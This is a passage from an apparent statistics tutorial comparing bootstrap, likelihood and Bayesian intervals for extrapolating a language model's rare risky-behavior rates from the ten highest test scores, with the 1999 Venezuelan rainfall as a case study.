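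Resampling the residuals adds even less information. The developer keeps the ten fitted values, adds a randomly chosen residual to each, and refits. This reproduces the standard error that the regression program prints, multiplied by $\sqrt{8/10}$ because the method doesn't correct for the two fitted parameters. In the running example, the result is 0.055, or 2.0% of the slope.

Both schemes treat the ten points as independent, so neither can reproduce the shared shifts that cause most of the error in the slope. *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions* (2023) proves a related result for regressions in which both variables are ranks. In these regressions, the error in the ranks is of the same order as the rest of the sampling error, however large the sample. The usual standard errors therefore stay wrong, including the robust ones that resampling points would approximate, and they can be either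 too large or too small.

A developer could also resample the ten scores and rank them again each time. This restores most of the missing variation, because the gaps now change along with the order, but the number of queries in the tail stays fixed at ten. De Haan and Zhou (2021), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, choose to resample the whole dataset instead, because resampling only the largest observations does not seem to randomize them enough.

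### Resampling the queries

The nonparametric bootstrap goes back to the full list of test queries:

1. Draw 1,000 queries at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 tested. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Sort their scores and keep the ten highest, counting repeats separately.
3. Fit the tail to these ten scores and compute the forecast for $n$.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.
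5. Sort the forecasts and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The limits in step 5 form the percentile interval. The procedure reuses the elicitation probabilities, so it needs no new answers from the language model. Because it sorts the scores again each time, neighboring points move together.

Its trouble is at the very top. No resample can contain a score higher than the observed maximum. The chance that a resample contains the maximum at all is

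$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

In the running example, the highest resampled score is therefore −1.15 in 63% of resamples and −1.45 in another 23%. The highest score in a new evaluation would vary smoothly, with a standard deviation of about 0.38, and would often exceed −1.15.

Repeats also distort the gaps between scores. Two scores in an exponential tail are never equal, but the ten highest scores in a resample come from only six or seven different queries on average, so about a third of the gaps are zero. The remaining gaps are correspondingly too long, and in about 46% of resamples the top ten include scores below the original sample's tenth-highest.

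The forecast itself can still rise above its original value, because about 26% of resamples contain the riskiest query at least twice, and the extra copies flatten the line. The bootstrap therefore produces a range for $Q(n)$, but that range depends on very few numbers. When there are many excesses over the threshold, the bootstrap standard error of the mean excess is close to the standard deviation of the excesses divided by the square root of their number. The nine excesses in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.083, or 28% of the estimate, compared with the 33% that an exponential tail implies. Across repeated studies, the variance of nine exponential values has a standard deviation almost as large as its mean, so the bootstrap would often give a much narrower or much wider interval than it should.

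### When it works in theory

Bickel and Freedman (1981), in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, proved that the bootstrap gives the right answer in large samples for many statistics, but also gave counterexamples. One, as de Haan and Zhou recount, is estimating the upper endpoint of a distribution with the sample maximum. The 63% spike at the observed maximum doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the bootstrap distribution never approaches the true one. Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, showed that resampling can still yield valid confidence intervals for an endpoint in some situations. The counterexample applies to the plain bootstrap distribution of the maximum and doesn't show whether the bootstrap also fails for estimators that average over many high scores.

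The theory is much more favorable for those estimators. Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, proved that resampling the whole dataset is valid in large samples for the shape and scale of the tail, extreme quantiles and tail probabilities. Their estimators require positive data. Elicitation scores can be negative, but the estimators can be applied to $1/(-\log p)$, which is always positive and whose logarithm is the score. One component of the estimators is then the mean excess.

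The proof has three conditions that matter here. First, the number of highest scores used in the fit, $k$, must grow without limit while its share of the sample shrinks to zero. Second, the tail must approach its limiting form fast enough that the resulting bias is negligible compared with the random error. Third, the extrapolation must not be too long, meaning that $\log(n/m)$ must become small compared with $\sqrt{k}$.

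The Gumbel-tail method fails the condition on $k$ because $k$ never grows. Jones and colleagues fit ten points whether the evaluation has 100 queries or 1,000. The number of copies of the riskiest query in a resample has almost the same distribution for a thousand queries as for a million, and a ten-point fit depends on that number much as the maximum does. More testing therefore doesn't bring the bootstrap distribution closer to the true one.

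The limit on extrapolation is no easier to meet. A limit theorem doesn't specify how small is small enough in a single study, but for $n/m=100$ and $k=10$ the two quantities are 4.6 and $\sqrt{k}=3.2$. Making $\sqrt{k}$ five times as large as 4.6 would take about 530 points. That is more than half of the 1,000 queries, and few people would consider so large a share a tail. In an insurance example with 2,156 fire claims, Litvinova and Silvapulle found the estimated tail probability stable for $k$ between 45 and 105.

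De Haan and Zhou reach a similar result with a different argument, which explains why the bootstrap works when it does. They write each high quantile in a resample as the true quantile plus two independent random terms of the same form, one from drawing the original sample and one from resampling it. The difference between the resampled and original estimates then contains only the resampling term, whose distribution matches that of the original error. The argument covers estimators that are approximately linear in the high quantiles. If the tail hasn't quite reached its limiting form, the bootstrap still gives the right standard deviation, but the original and resampled estimates all share the same bias, so the interval has the right width but is shifted by that bias. In their simulations of the standard deviation for a realistic sample of 2,000, the smallest $k$ was 100.

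Published results disagree on these conditions. Geluk and de Haan (2002), in *On bootstrap sample size in extreme value theory*, claimed that the resample must be much smaller than the sample even for an intermediate quantile, such as the threshold where the fit begins. The two later proofs reach the opposite conclusion, and de Haan coauthored one of them. The disagreement matters little in practice for a ten-point fit, because ten points are too few to count as intermediate.

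### Smaller resamples

The standard remedy when bootstrapping the maximum is to draw fewer queries in each resample than the sample contains. Statisticians call this the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap, where $n$ is the sample size. Those letters have other meanings here, so we write $r$ for the resample size.

With $r=100$ draws from 1,000 queries, only 9.5% of resamples contain the riskiest query, so the highest resampled score ranges over dozens of observed values. The ten highest scores come from nine or ten different queries, and the resample resembles a real evaluation of 100 queries. In large samples, the method is valid for the maximum if $r$ grows while its ratio to the sample size shrinks to zero.

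However, the resamples describe the error of a smaller study. The ten highest of 100 scores represent the top 10% of queries, whereas the original fit used the top 1%. If the tail is exponential over that whole range, the relative error of the tail scale is the same in both, so the bootstrap estimate of it applies to the original fit without adjustment. If it isn't, the bootstrap measures the behavior of a part of the distribution that the forecast doesn't use. Keeping to the top 1% would leave one score per resample, which is too few for a fit.

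Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet show that smaller resamples lose efficiency wherever the ordinary bootstrap works, although extrapolating across resample sizes can avoid the loss. Litvinova and Silvapulle, however, cite evidence that smaller resamples do not appear to perform well at real sample sizes. A developer still has to choose the resample size $r$, which is difficult with 1,000 queries because a small $r$ reaches into the body of the distribution and a large one brings back the ties.

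### Simulating from the fitted tail

The parametric bootstrap avoids ties by drawing new scores from the fitted distribution. This requires a proper distribution, and the regression line isn't quite one. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) points out that a line with a freely fitted intercept typically doesn't give a survival probability of 1 at the bottom of the tail. In the running example, the line puts 0.95% of queries above the tenth score, where the plotted value is 1%. A simple solution is to take only the tail scale from the fit and start the exponential tail at the tenth score.

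With the mean excess as the estimate, the steps are:

1. Set the tail scale to its estimate, $\hat\sigma=0.30$, and the starting point to the tenth score, −2.00.
2. Draw nine exponential values with mean 0.30 and add each to −2.00. These are the nine highest scores of a simulated evaluation.
3. Compute the mean excess of the simulated scores, $\hat\sigma^*$, and the forecast that follows from it.
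4. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The tenth score should strictly vary from one simulation to the next too, but it contributes little to the error.

For this estimator the computer is unnecessary, because $18\,\hat\sigma^*/\hat\sigma$ has a chi-square distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. The percentile limits are

$$\frac{8.23}{18}\,\hat\sigma=0.46\,\hat\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{31.53}{18}\,\hat\sigma=1.75\,\hat\sigma,$$

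whereas the exact interval runs from 0.57 to 2.19 times the estimate. For the forecast at $n=100{,}000$, the percentile interval goes from 0.06 to 0.82, and the exact one from 0.10 to 0.92.

The percentile interval is too low at both ends because it doesn't invert the ratio of the estimate to the true value. In 95% of studies, the estimate lies between 0.46 and 1.75 times the true tail scale, so the true scale lies between $1/1.75=0.57$ and $1/0.46=2.19$ times the estimate. The percentile interval instead runs from 0.46 to 1.75 times the estimate. This would do no harm if the errors were symmetric, but with nine exponential gaps they are strongly skewed.

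The coverage follows from the same chi-square distribution. The true scale lies above the upper limit when $\sigma>1.75\,\hat\sigma$, which means

$$\chi^2_{18}=\frac{18\,\hat\sigma}{\sigma}<\frac{18}{1.75}\approx 10.28,$$

and this has probability 7.75%. The true scale lies below the lower limit when the chi-square variable exceeds 39.37, with probability 0.25%. So the interval covers the truth in 92.0% of studies, which looks like a minor shortfall until one sees that 97% of the misses understate the risk. The upper limit fails about three times as often as the 2.5% a reader would expect.

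An upper bound reported alone also under-covers. The 95th percentile of the simulated estimates is 1.60 times the original estimate, and the true scale exceeds it in 11.5% of studies instead of 5%. In the running example, this bound on the elicitation probability is 0.76, while the exact bound is 0.87. The percentile interval is well known to perform poorly in small samples generally, and Hesterberg (2014) writes that it "badly under-covers" there.

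### Correcting the skew

Statisticians have devised several ways to turn the same simulated estimates into better limits.

The basic interval uses the simulated errors, $\hat\sigma^*-\hat\sigma$, in place of the real error and subtracts them from the estimate. The limits become $2\hat\sigma-1.75\hat\sigma=0.25\,\hat\sigma$ and $2\hat\sigma-0.46\hat\sigma=1.54\,\hat\sigma$. This inverts the errors in the right direction but assumes that their size doesn't depend on the true scale, when it is proportional to it. The result is worse than the percentile interval, with the true scale above the upper limit in 13.6% of studies.

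Doing the same calculation with $\log\hat\sigma$ fixes the problem, because a proportional error becomes constant on the log scale. Subtracting logarithms corresponds to dividing the original values, so the limits are $\hat\sigma/1.75$ and $\hat\sigma/0.46$, which match the exact interval.

The studentized interval, or bootstrap-$t$, divides each simulated error by the standard error estimated from the same simulated data. The standard error of the mean excess is a third of the tail scale, so each simulation yields

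$$t^*=\frac{\hat\sigma^*-\hat\sigma}{\hat\sigma^*/3}.$$

95% of these values fall between −3.56 and 1.29, whereas a normal approximation would give −1.96 and 1.96. The range is asymmetric because a simulation that underestimates the scale also underestimates its standard error. Multiplying the endpoints −3.56 and 1.29 by the standard error from the real data, $\hat\sigma/3$, and subtracting the results from the estimate gives the exact limits again.

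The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, BCa for short, keeps the percentile approach but changes which percentiles to use. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, describe it as correcting three assumptions of the textbook interval: that the estimate is normally distributed, that it is unbiased, and that its variance is constant. For a limit that would ordinarily use the normal value $z$ (−1.96 or 1.96), BCa takes the percentile

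$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a normal value into a probability. The bias correction $z_0$ comes from the share of simulated estimates that fall below the original one. That share is 54.4%, so $z_0=0.111$. The acceleration $a$ measures how fast the standard error changes with the true value, and for nine exponential gaps it is $1/9$. With these values BCa uses the 7.75th and 99.75th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, and the limits agree with the exact ones to two decimals.

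Estimating the 99.75th percentile takes many simulations because only 1 in 400 values lies above it. Efron and Narasimhan used 16,000 simulations in a similar problem, the ratio of two variance estimates. With that many, about 40 values would lie above the 99.75th percentile.

Calibration finds the right percentile by trial. The developer treats $\hat\sigma$ as the true scale, simulates many studies from it, runs the percentile procedure on each one, and checks how often each limit fails. The developer has to adjust the two limits separately, because widening the interval until its total coverage reaches 95% would still leave almost every miss on the upper side. With separate adjustment, calibration leads to the same percentiles as BCa.

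| Parametric bootstrap version | Limits for the tail scale, as multiples of the estimate | Truth above upper limit | Forecast interval at $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.46 to 1.75 | 7.75% | 0.06 to 0.82 |
| Basic | 0.25 to 1.54 | 13.6% | 0.01 to 0.74 |
| Basic, on the log scale | 0.57 to 2.19 | 2.5% | 0.10 to 0.92 |
| Studentized | 0.57 to 2.19 | 2.5% | 0.10 to 0.92 |
| BCa | 0.57 to 2.19 | 2.5% | 0.10 to 0.92 |
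| Calibrated, each limit separately | 0.57 to 2.19 | 2.5% | 0.10 to 0.92 |

These repairs work with so few points because the distribution of $\hat\sigma/\sigma$ does not depend on $\sigma$, so simulating from a wrong value of $\sigma$ still gives the right distribution of relative errors. The general theory shows only that the coverage error of BCa shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, instead of one over its square root. With nine gaps, that result alone would be weak assurance.

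The same property holds for the regression line. If every score doubles, the fitted tail scale doubles, and if every score rises by 1, so does the forecast. The forecast error divided by the estimated tail scale therefore has the same distribution for every exponential tail. A developer can simulate this distribution once, refitting the published regression to each simulated sample, and obtain an interval with exact coverage, apart from simulation error, for the Gumbel-tail forecast itself. The interval should be computed on the score scale and converted to probabilities only at the end, because the basic interval computed directly on elicitation probabilities would have a lower limit of −0.04 in the running example.

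Studentizing also removes the bias from plotting plain ranks, whereas the percentile interval increases it. With the axes swapped, the tail scale used to simulate the data is already too high by a factor of 1.21 on average. Refitting inflates it again, so the simulated estimates average about 1.46 times the true scale. This raises the upper limit and may hide the percentile method's shortfall, but only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

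A small extension gives a prediction interval for the worst query in a deployment. Each simulation draws both an evaluation and a deployment, then computes how far the deployment's highest score lies above the evaluation's tenth-highest score, divided by the estimated tail scale. Each limit of the interval is the real evaluation's tenth-highest score plus its estimated tail scale times a percentile of this ratio.

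The same corrections work less well on resampled queries, because they estimate the skew from the data instead of taking it from the exponential model. The nine excesses in the running example give an acceleration of 0.056, half the theoretical value. With that value, BCa's upper limit would be about 2.0 times the estimate instead of 2.19, even if everything else were right. Calibration requires resampling the resamples, and only 47% of those second-round datasets contain the riskiest query. In the simulations of Litvinova and Silvapulle, which resampled whole datasets and also estimated the tail shape, the plain percentile interval did better than the basic and studentized versions, whereas the studentized version does better when the tail is exactly exponential.

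## What theory says about profile likelihood and Bayesian intervals

The bootstrap estimates how the forecast would vary if the evaluation were repeated. Likelihood and Bayesian methods instead keep the ten scores fixed and compare how well different tails fit them. The two methods differ in how they turn this comparison into an interval.

### The likelihood interval for an exponential tail

The likelihood of a tail scale is the probability density that it gives to the observed data. In an exponential tail, an excess $z$ over the tenth score has density $e^{-z/\sigma}/\sigma$. Multiplying the densities of the nine excesses and taking the logarithm gives

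$$\ell(\sigma)=-9\log\sigma-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{9}z_i=-9\left(\log\sigma+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is highest when $\sigma$ equals the mean excess $\hat\sigma$. A standard result says that, in large samples, twice the drop in log-likelihood from the maximum to the true value follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution stays below 3.84 with probability 95%, so the interval keeps every $\sigma$ for which

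$$18\left(\log\frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma}+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}-1\right)\le 3.84.$$

The solutions run from 0.55 to 2.08 times the estimate. The exact interval runs from 0.57 to 2.19.

In the running example, the forecast is $Q_\psi(n)=\psi_{(10)}+6.9\,\sigma$. Each forecast value corresponds to one tail scale, $\sigma=(Q_\psi(n)-\psi_{(10)})/6.9$, and has the same likelihood as that scale. Substituting the limits for $\sigma$ into the forecast formula therefore gives the limits for the forecast, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 at $n=100{,}000$.

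The textbook symmetric interval runs from 0.35 to 1.65 times the estimated tail scale, but its lower end is far less plausible than its upper end. The likelihood of the nine gaps is about 1,700 times as high at the estimate, which is the mean excess, as at the lower limit, but only 2.6 times as high as at the upper limit. The interval therefore includes small tail scales that the data almost rule out and excludes large ones that fit nearly as well as the estimate. This happens because a tail scale that is too small makes the highest observed score very improbable, whereas one that is too large only makes the observed scores somewhat lower than expected.

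The symmetric interval also depends on the scale of measurement, as the regression interval did. It is 0.03 to 0.78 when computed for the score and then converted to a probability, but −0.10 to 0.89 when computed for the probability directly. The likelihood interval is the same on both scales, and *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* gives this as an important reason to prefer it for high quantiles.

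### What the chi-square cut gets wrong

With nine gaps, the chi-square distribution is an approximation, but we can calculate its error because $18\hat\sigma/\sigma$ has a known distribution. The true tail scale lies above the upper limit in 3.3% of studies and below the lower limit in 1.9%. Total coverage is 94.8%, so the approximation is good overall, but the interval understates the risk more often than it overstates it. A one-sided 95% upper bound from the likelihood is too low in 6.3% of studies.

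Raising the cut from 3.84 to about 3.91 would bring total coverage to 95% and leave the imbalance almost unchanged. A higher-order correction deals with both. It starts from the likelihood root,

$$R(\sigma)=\operatorname{sign}(\hat\sigma-\sigma)\sqrt{2\{\ell(\hat\sigma)-\ell(\sigma)\}},$$

which is approximately standard normal at the true value, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. The corrected version is

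$$R^{*}=R+\frac{1}{R}\log\frac{U}{R},$$

and its error shrinks like one over the sample size to the power 3/2. Here $U$ is a second measure of the distance between $\sigma$ and the estimate. For an exponential tail with nine gaps it is $3(\hat\sigma/\sigma-1)$. At the exact upper limit, 2.19 times the estimate, $R$ is −2.08 and $U$ is −1.63, which gives $R^{*}=-1.96$. At the exact lower limit $R^{*}$ is 1.96. The corrected likelihood interval therefore agrees with the exact one to two decimals, even with so few points.

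The exponential tail is an easy case because it has a single parameter. For other models, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* obtains $U$ by approximating the model near the data with one from the exponential family, for which very accurate formulas exist. The paper applies this method to 142 days of heavy rain at an airport in Venezuela and estimates the median of the highest daily rainfall in 50 years at 148 mm. The ordinary likelihood interval is 109 to 247 mm, and the corrected one is 120 to 261 mm. Both extend much further above the estimate than below it. The paper's simulations used samples of at least 20 excesses, so they don't establish how well the correction works with nine when the tail has more than one unknown parameter.

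### Letting the tail shape vary

So far the tail has been exponential by assumption. The generalized Pareto distribution adds a tail shape $\xi$:

$$\Pr(\text{excess}>z)=\left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

As $\xi$ approaches zero this becomes the exponential tail. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail, and a negative $\xi$ gives one that stops at $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the threshold. In the running example the forecast becomes

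$$Q_\psi(n)=\psi_{(10)}+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(1000^{\,\xi}-1\right),$$

with the same extrapolation factor of 1,000 as before.

Many combinations of shape and scale now give the same forecast. The profile likelihood of a forecast is the highest likelihood that any of them achieves:

1. Choose a candidate value of $Q_\psi(n)$.
2. For each shape $\xi$, set the scale to $\sigma=\xi\,(Q_\psi(n)-\psi_{(10)})/(1000^{\,\xi}-1)$, so that the tail passes through the candidate.
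3. Compute the log-likelihood of the nine excesses for each shape and keep the highest.
4. Repeat for other candidates, and retain those within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

For the running example, the best-fitting shape is −0.32. With this shape, no score can exceed −0.75, so no query would produce the behavior more than 12% of the time, and the forecast at $n=100{,}000$ drops from 0.39 to 0.09. The fit is hardly better than the exponential one, because the log-likelihood improves by only 0.25 and would need to improve by 1.92 to be significant at the 5% level.

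The 95% profile interval for the elicitation probability runs from 0.04, slightly below the highest probability seen in the test, to above 0.9999. The interval for the shape runs from −1, the edge of the permitted range, to about 0.9. Below −1 the likelihood has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the end of the tail approaches the highest score. The usual large-sample theory already fails at −0.5. Ten scores are too few to distinguish a tail that ends just above the data from one that reaches certainty well before the deployment is over.

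The best estimate is also biased. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* reports that maximum likelihood underestimates the tail shape on average in samples of up to 60 excesses, even when the generalized Pareto model is correct. It also overestimates the scale, which partly offsets this error, but long extrapolations are still too low.

### The posterior for an exponential tail

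A Bayesian multiplies the likelihood by a prior density for the unknowns. Suppose the tail is exponential and the prior density of $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$. This prior treats all factors of two alike, so a tail scale between 0.1 and 0.2 is as probable as one between 0.2 and 0.4. The posterior is

$$p(\sigma\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\times\sigma^{-9}e^{-9\hat\sigma/\sigma}=\sigma^{-10}e^{-9\hat\sigma/\sigma}.$$

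Changing variables shows that $18\,\hat\sigma/\sigma$ has a chi-square distribution with 18 degrees of freedom under this posterior. The exact confidence interval used the same distribution for the same ratio, but with $\sigma$ fixed and $\hat\sigma$ varying from study to study. The 95% credible interval is therefore also 0.57 to 2.19 times the estimate, and it also covers the true scale in 95% of repeated studies.

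The agreement depends on the prior. Two other priors, one flat in $\sigma$ and one flat in the rate $1/\sigma$, look equally neutral but give noticeably different limits with nine gaps.

| Prior density for $\sigma$ | Limits, as multiples of the estimate | Truth above upper limit | Truth below lower limit | Forecast interval at $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sigma$ (flat in $\log\sigma$) | 0.57 to 2.19 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.10 to 0.92 |
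| Constant (flat in $\sigma$) | 0.62 to 2.61 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 0.13 to 0.97 |
| $1/\sigma^2$ (flat in $1/\sigma$) | 0.53 to 1.88 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.08 to 0.86 |

All three intervals have total coverage between 93% and 95%, but the rate of the safety-relevant error, a true value above the upper limit, varies among them by a factor of six.

A developer may also have real prior information, for example from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the developer estimated that version's tail scale as $\sigma_0$ from nine gaps, and simply adds those nine to the new ones. If the tail scale has stayed the same and the old estimate was right, the resulting 95% interval covers the true value in 99.4% of studies. If the new model's tail scale is twice $\sigma_0$, it lies above the upper limit in 17% of studies, and if it is three times $\sigma_0$, in 36%. A 95% credible interval from a proper prior has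 95% coverage on average over true values drawn from that prior, but it can over-cover near the prior's center and under-cover far from it. This matters for safety tests because they are meant to detect new models with unexpectedly heavy tails.

### Priors for the tail shape

The prior needs to be chosen more carefully when the shape is unknown. Many default priors, such as $1/\sigma$, are improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite. This is harmless if the posterior is proper, but sometimes the posterior is improper too, and then no credible interval exists. Northrop and Attalides (2015), in *Posterior propriety in Bayesian extreme value analyses using reference priors*, worked out when this happens for the generalized Pareto distribution. With a prior density of $1/\sigma$ for the scale, any proper prior for the shape gives a proper posterior. The table below gives their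 results for three standard default priors, and its last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Prior, as a function of the shape | Proper posterior? | Prior probability of a bounded tail | Prior probability of a shape above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys: $\dfrac{1}{(1+\xi)\sqrt{1+2\xi}}$ for $\xi>-\tfrac12$ | Yes, with one or more excesses | 50% | 33% |
| Maximal data information: $e^{-\xi}$ | Never | Undefined | Undefined |
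| The same, restricted to $\xi\ge-1$ | Yes, with one or more excesses | 63% | 14% |
| Uniform | Yes, with three or more excesses | Undefined | Undefined |

The Jeffreys prior comes from a general rule that gives equivalent answers however the model is parameterized. The maximal data information prior fails to give a proper posterior because it rises without limit as the shape parameter becomes more negative. Northrop and Attalides warn that simulation may not reveal this, since the sampled values can look reasonable. Replacing an improper prior with a very wide normal one doesn't fix the problem if the posterior would become improper as the normal's width grows without limit.

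A proper posterior can still depend heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior assigns a third of its probability to shapes above 1, for which the average excess is infinite. That would hardly matter with thousands of excesses. The large-sample standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ excesses, or about 0.33 for nine excesses from an exponential tail. If a developer's prior for the shape is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the usual weighting by precision gives those nine excesses 8% of the weight. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, they get 26%. Under the narrower prior, the data would need 100 excesses to have the same weight as the prior.

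The forecast is very sensitive to values of the shape that the data can barely distinguish. For the running example, with the scale fitted separately for each shape:

| Tail shape | Best-fitting tail scale | Log-likelihood | Forecast elicitation probability at $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.35 | 2.08 | 0.14 |
| −0.1 | 0.32 | 1.99 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.72 | 0.63 |
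| 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.56 | 0.87 |

The likelihood is only 1.7 times as high at a shape of −0.2 as at 0.2, so a prior that mildly favored heavy tails would reverse the order and move the forecast from 0.14 to 0.87. The Gumbel-tail method in effect puts all its prior probability on a shape of zero. A narrow prior around zero relaxes this a little, but the prior still mostly determines the interval, and coverage depends on whether the tail shapes of real language models fall where the prior puts most of its probability.

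The developer can treat the decision to use ten scores the same way. *A Predictive Approach to Tail Probability Estimation* assigns prior probabilities to a set of thresholds and computes a predictive distribution for each, so the choice of threshold becomes another source of uncertainty. For a ten-point fit, the candidates would include lower thresholds, which include more scores but make an exponential tail harder to defend.

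### Predicting the worst query

To forecast the worst query instead of $Q(n)$, a Bayesian uses the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the distribution of the future outcome over the posterior. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) describes this method as natural and widely used. According to the paper, a frequentist alternative, predictive likelihood, is of limited use for extremes because it relies on a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the sample's information about the parameters. The generalized Pareto model has no such statistic, although an exponential tail does (the mean excess).

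Start with a single future query. In an exponential tail, a query above the threshold exceeds it by more than $x$ with probability $e^{-x/\sigma}$. Averaging over the posterior from the $1/\sigma$ prior gives

$$\Pr(\text{excess}>x\mid\text{data})=\left(1+\frac{x}{9\hat\sigma}\right)^{-9}.$$

This is a generalized Pareto tail with shape $1/9$. The tail itself is exponential, but not knowing its scale makes the forecast heavy-tailed. Under this forecast, the next query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the score that corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.72. Inserting the mean excess into the exponential formula gave 0.39 for the same 1 in 100,000 chance.

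Averaged over repeated evaluations, a random query exceeds the forecast that ignores uncertainty about $\sigma$ with a probability of about 5.9 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, found the same kind of error in weather statistics. With 50 annual values and a three-parameter model fitted by maximum likelihood, simulated weather exceeded the estimated 200-year level more than twice as often as it should have. They show that right Haar priors remove this bias completely. For an exponential tail, that prior is $1/\sigma$. The generalized Pareto distribution has no such prior, and for that model they found only a method that greatly reduced the bias.

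For the worst query in a deployment, write $M$ for the highest of the $n$ scores. About $10n/m=1{,}000$ deployment queries will exceed the evaluation's tenth score, so for a known tail scale

$$\Pr(M\le x\mid\sigma)\approx\exp\!\left\{-1000\,e^{-(x-\psi_{(10)})/\sigma}\right\}.$$

The predictive distribution is the average of this over the posterior,

$$\Pr(M\le x\mid\text{data})=\int_0^\infty \Pr(M\le x\mid\sigma)\,p(\sigma\mid\text{data})\,d\sigma.$$

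Simulation is the easiest way to compute it:

1. Draw a chi-square value $C$ with 18 degrees of freedom and set $\sigma=18\,\hat\sigma/C$. This is a draw from the posterior.
2. Draw a value $G$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, which supplies the luck of the deployment.
3. Set $M=\psi_{(10)}+\sigma\,(\log 1000+G)$ and convert it to an elicitation probability.
4. Repeat many times and read off the percentiles.

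In the running example the median for the worst of 100,000 queries is 0.47, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.10 to 0.96.

| What the interval allows for | 95% interval for the elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| Luck of the deployment only (tail scale known to be 0.30) | 0.25 to 0.73 |
| Uncertainty about the tail scale only (interval for $Q(n)$) | 0.10 to 0.92 |
| Both (worst query) | 0.10 to 0.96 |

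Uncertainty about the fit accounts for most of the predictive interval's width, and ignoring it distorts the upper bound most. A developer who treated the estimated scale as the truth would report a 95% upper bound of 0.68 for the worst query, compared with the predictive bound of 0.92. The worst query would exceed bounds computed this way in about 26% of deployments. The predictive interval nearly matches the parametric bootstrap's prediction interval for the worst query. Both intervals keep their stated coverage if the tail is exponential and the queries are independent, apart from the small error in the tenth score.

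### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. The resulting landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. An engineering analysis that fitted a Gumbel distribution to the annual maxima before 1999 had implied that this much rain would fall in a day only about once in 17 million years. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) reexamined the records to see whether better statistical methods would have given a warning.

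*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) shows the effect of each change and repeats the comparison for the flood that Hurricane Mitch brought to Lago de Managua in Nicaragua in 1998. The generalized extreme value distribution in the table is the counterpart of the generalized Pareto for maxima. It leaves the tail shape free, while the Gumbel distribution fixes it at zero. Each entry is the estimated average time between events of that size, calculated from data that exclude the event itself.

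| Model and method | Venezuelan rainfall, years | Lago de Managua flood, years |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, maximum likelihood | 17,600,000 | 823,570 |
| Gumbel, Bayesian predictive | 2,170,000 | 343,042 |
| Free shape, maximum likelihood | 4,280 | 916 |
| Free shape, Bayesian predictive | 660 | 311 |

Averaging over the posterior shortened the Venezuelan estimate by a factor of six to eight, depending on the model, while letting the shape parameter vary from zero shortened it by a factor of more than 3,000. A Bayesian analysis that fixes the shape at zero is still far off, even though it includes the uncertainty about the other parameters, because the posterior can only include tails that the model allows.

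Using daily readings instead of annual maxima also helped, reducing the estimate from 660 years to 260. Letting the wet and dry seasons have different tails reduced it further, to about 130 years. Under that model, the predictive probability of at least one such day in 50 years was about one in three. Sisson and colleagues then tested the assumption of two seasons by letting the number of seasons vary, and the estimate changed by less than a year.

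Coles and Pericchi acknowledge that it is easy to be wise after a catastrophe. They fitted their model only to data from before December 1999, but they already knew about the catastrophe when they chose it. The case is strong evidence that the standard analysis was overconfident, but weaker evidence that anyone would have estimated one in three beforehand.

The predictive approach can also overshoot. From 35 annual maxima at San Juan airport in Puerto Rico, the free-shape model put the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 609 mm by maximum likelihood and 1,404 mm by Bayesian prediction. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that values that high could be physically unrealistic, and structures built to withstand them may be unaffordable. Sisson and colleagues also tried capping the distribution at a physical limit, but advised doing so only where the limit is known. Elicitation probabilities have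 a known limit of 1, so the upper end of a heavy-tailed forecast can come very close to 1 but can't exceed it, as in the free-shape interval of 0.04 to above 0.9999.

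## Errors that come from assuming the wrong tail

The exact, bootstrap, likelihood and Bayesian intervals for an exponential tail agree closely because all four are computed assuming the line on the plot stays straight. They allow for error in its slope but not for a bend. The profile likelihood interval with a free shape parameter allowed for a bend and was far wider.

### What the zero shape contributes

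The generalized Pareto forecast lies $((10n/m)^{\xi}-1)/\xi$ tail scales above the tenth score, where $\xi$ is the shape.

With nine excesses, the large-sample standard error of the shape is about 0.33, so a developer who estimates a shape of zero can't rule out one third or minus one third. The table gives the distance for all three shapes, starting from the 1-in-100 level of a 1,000-query test.

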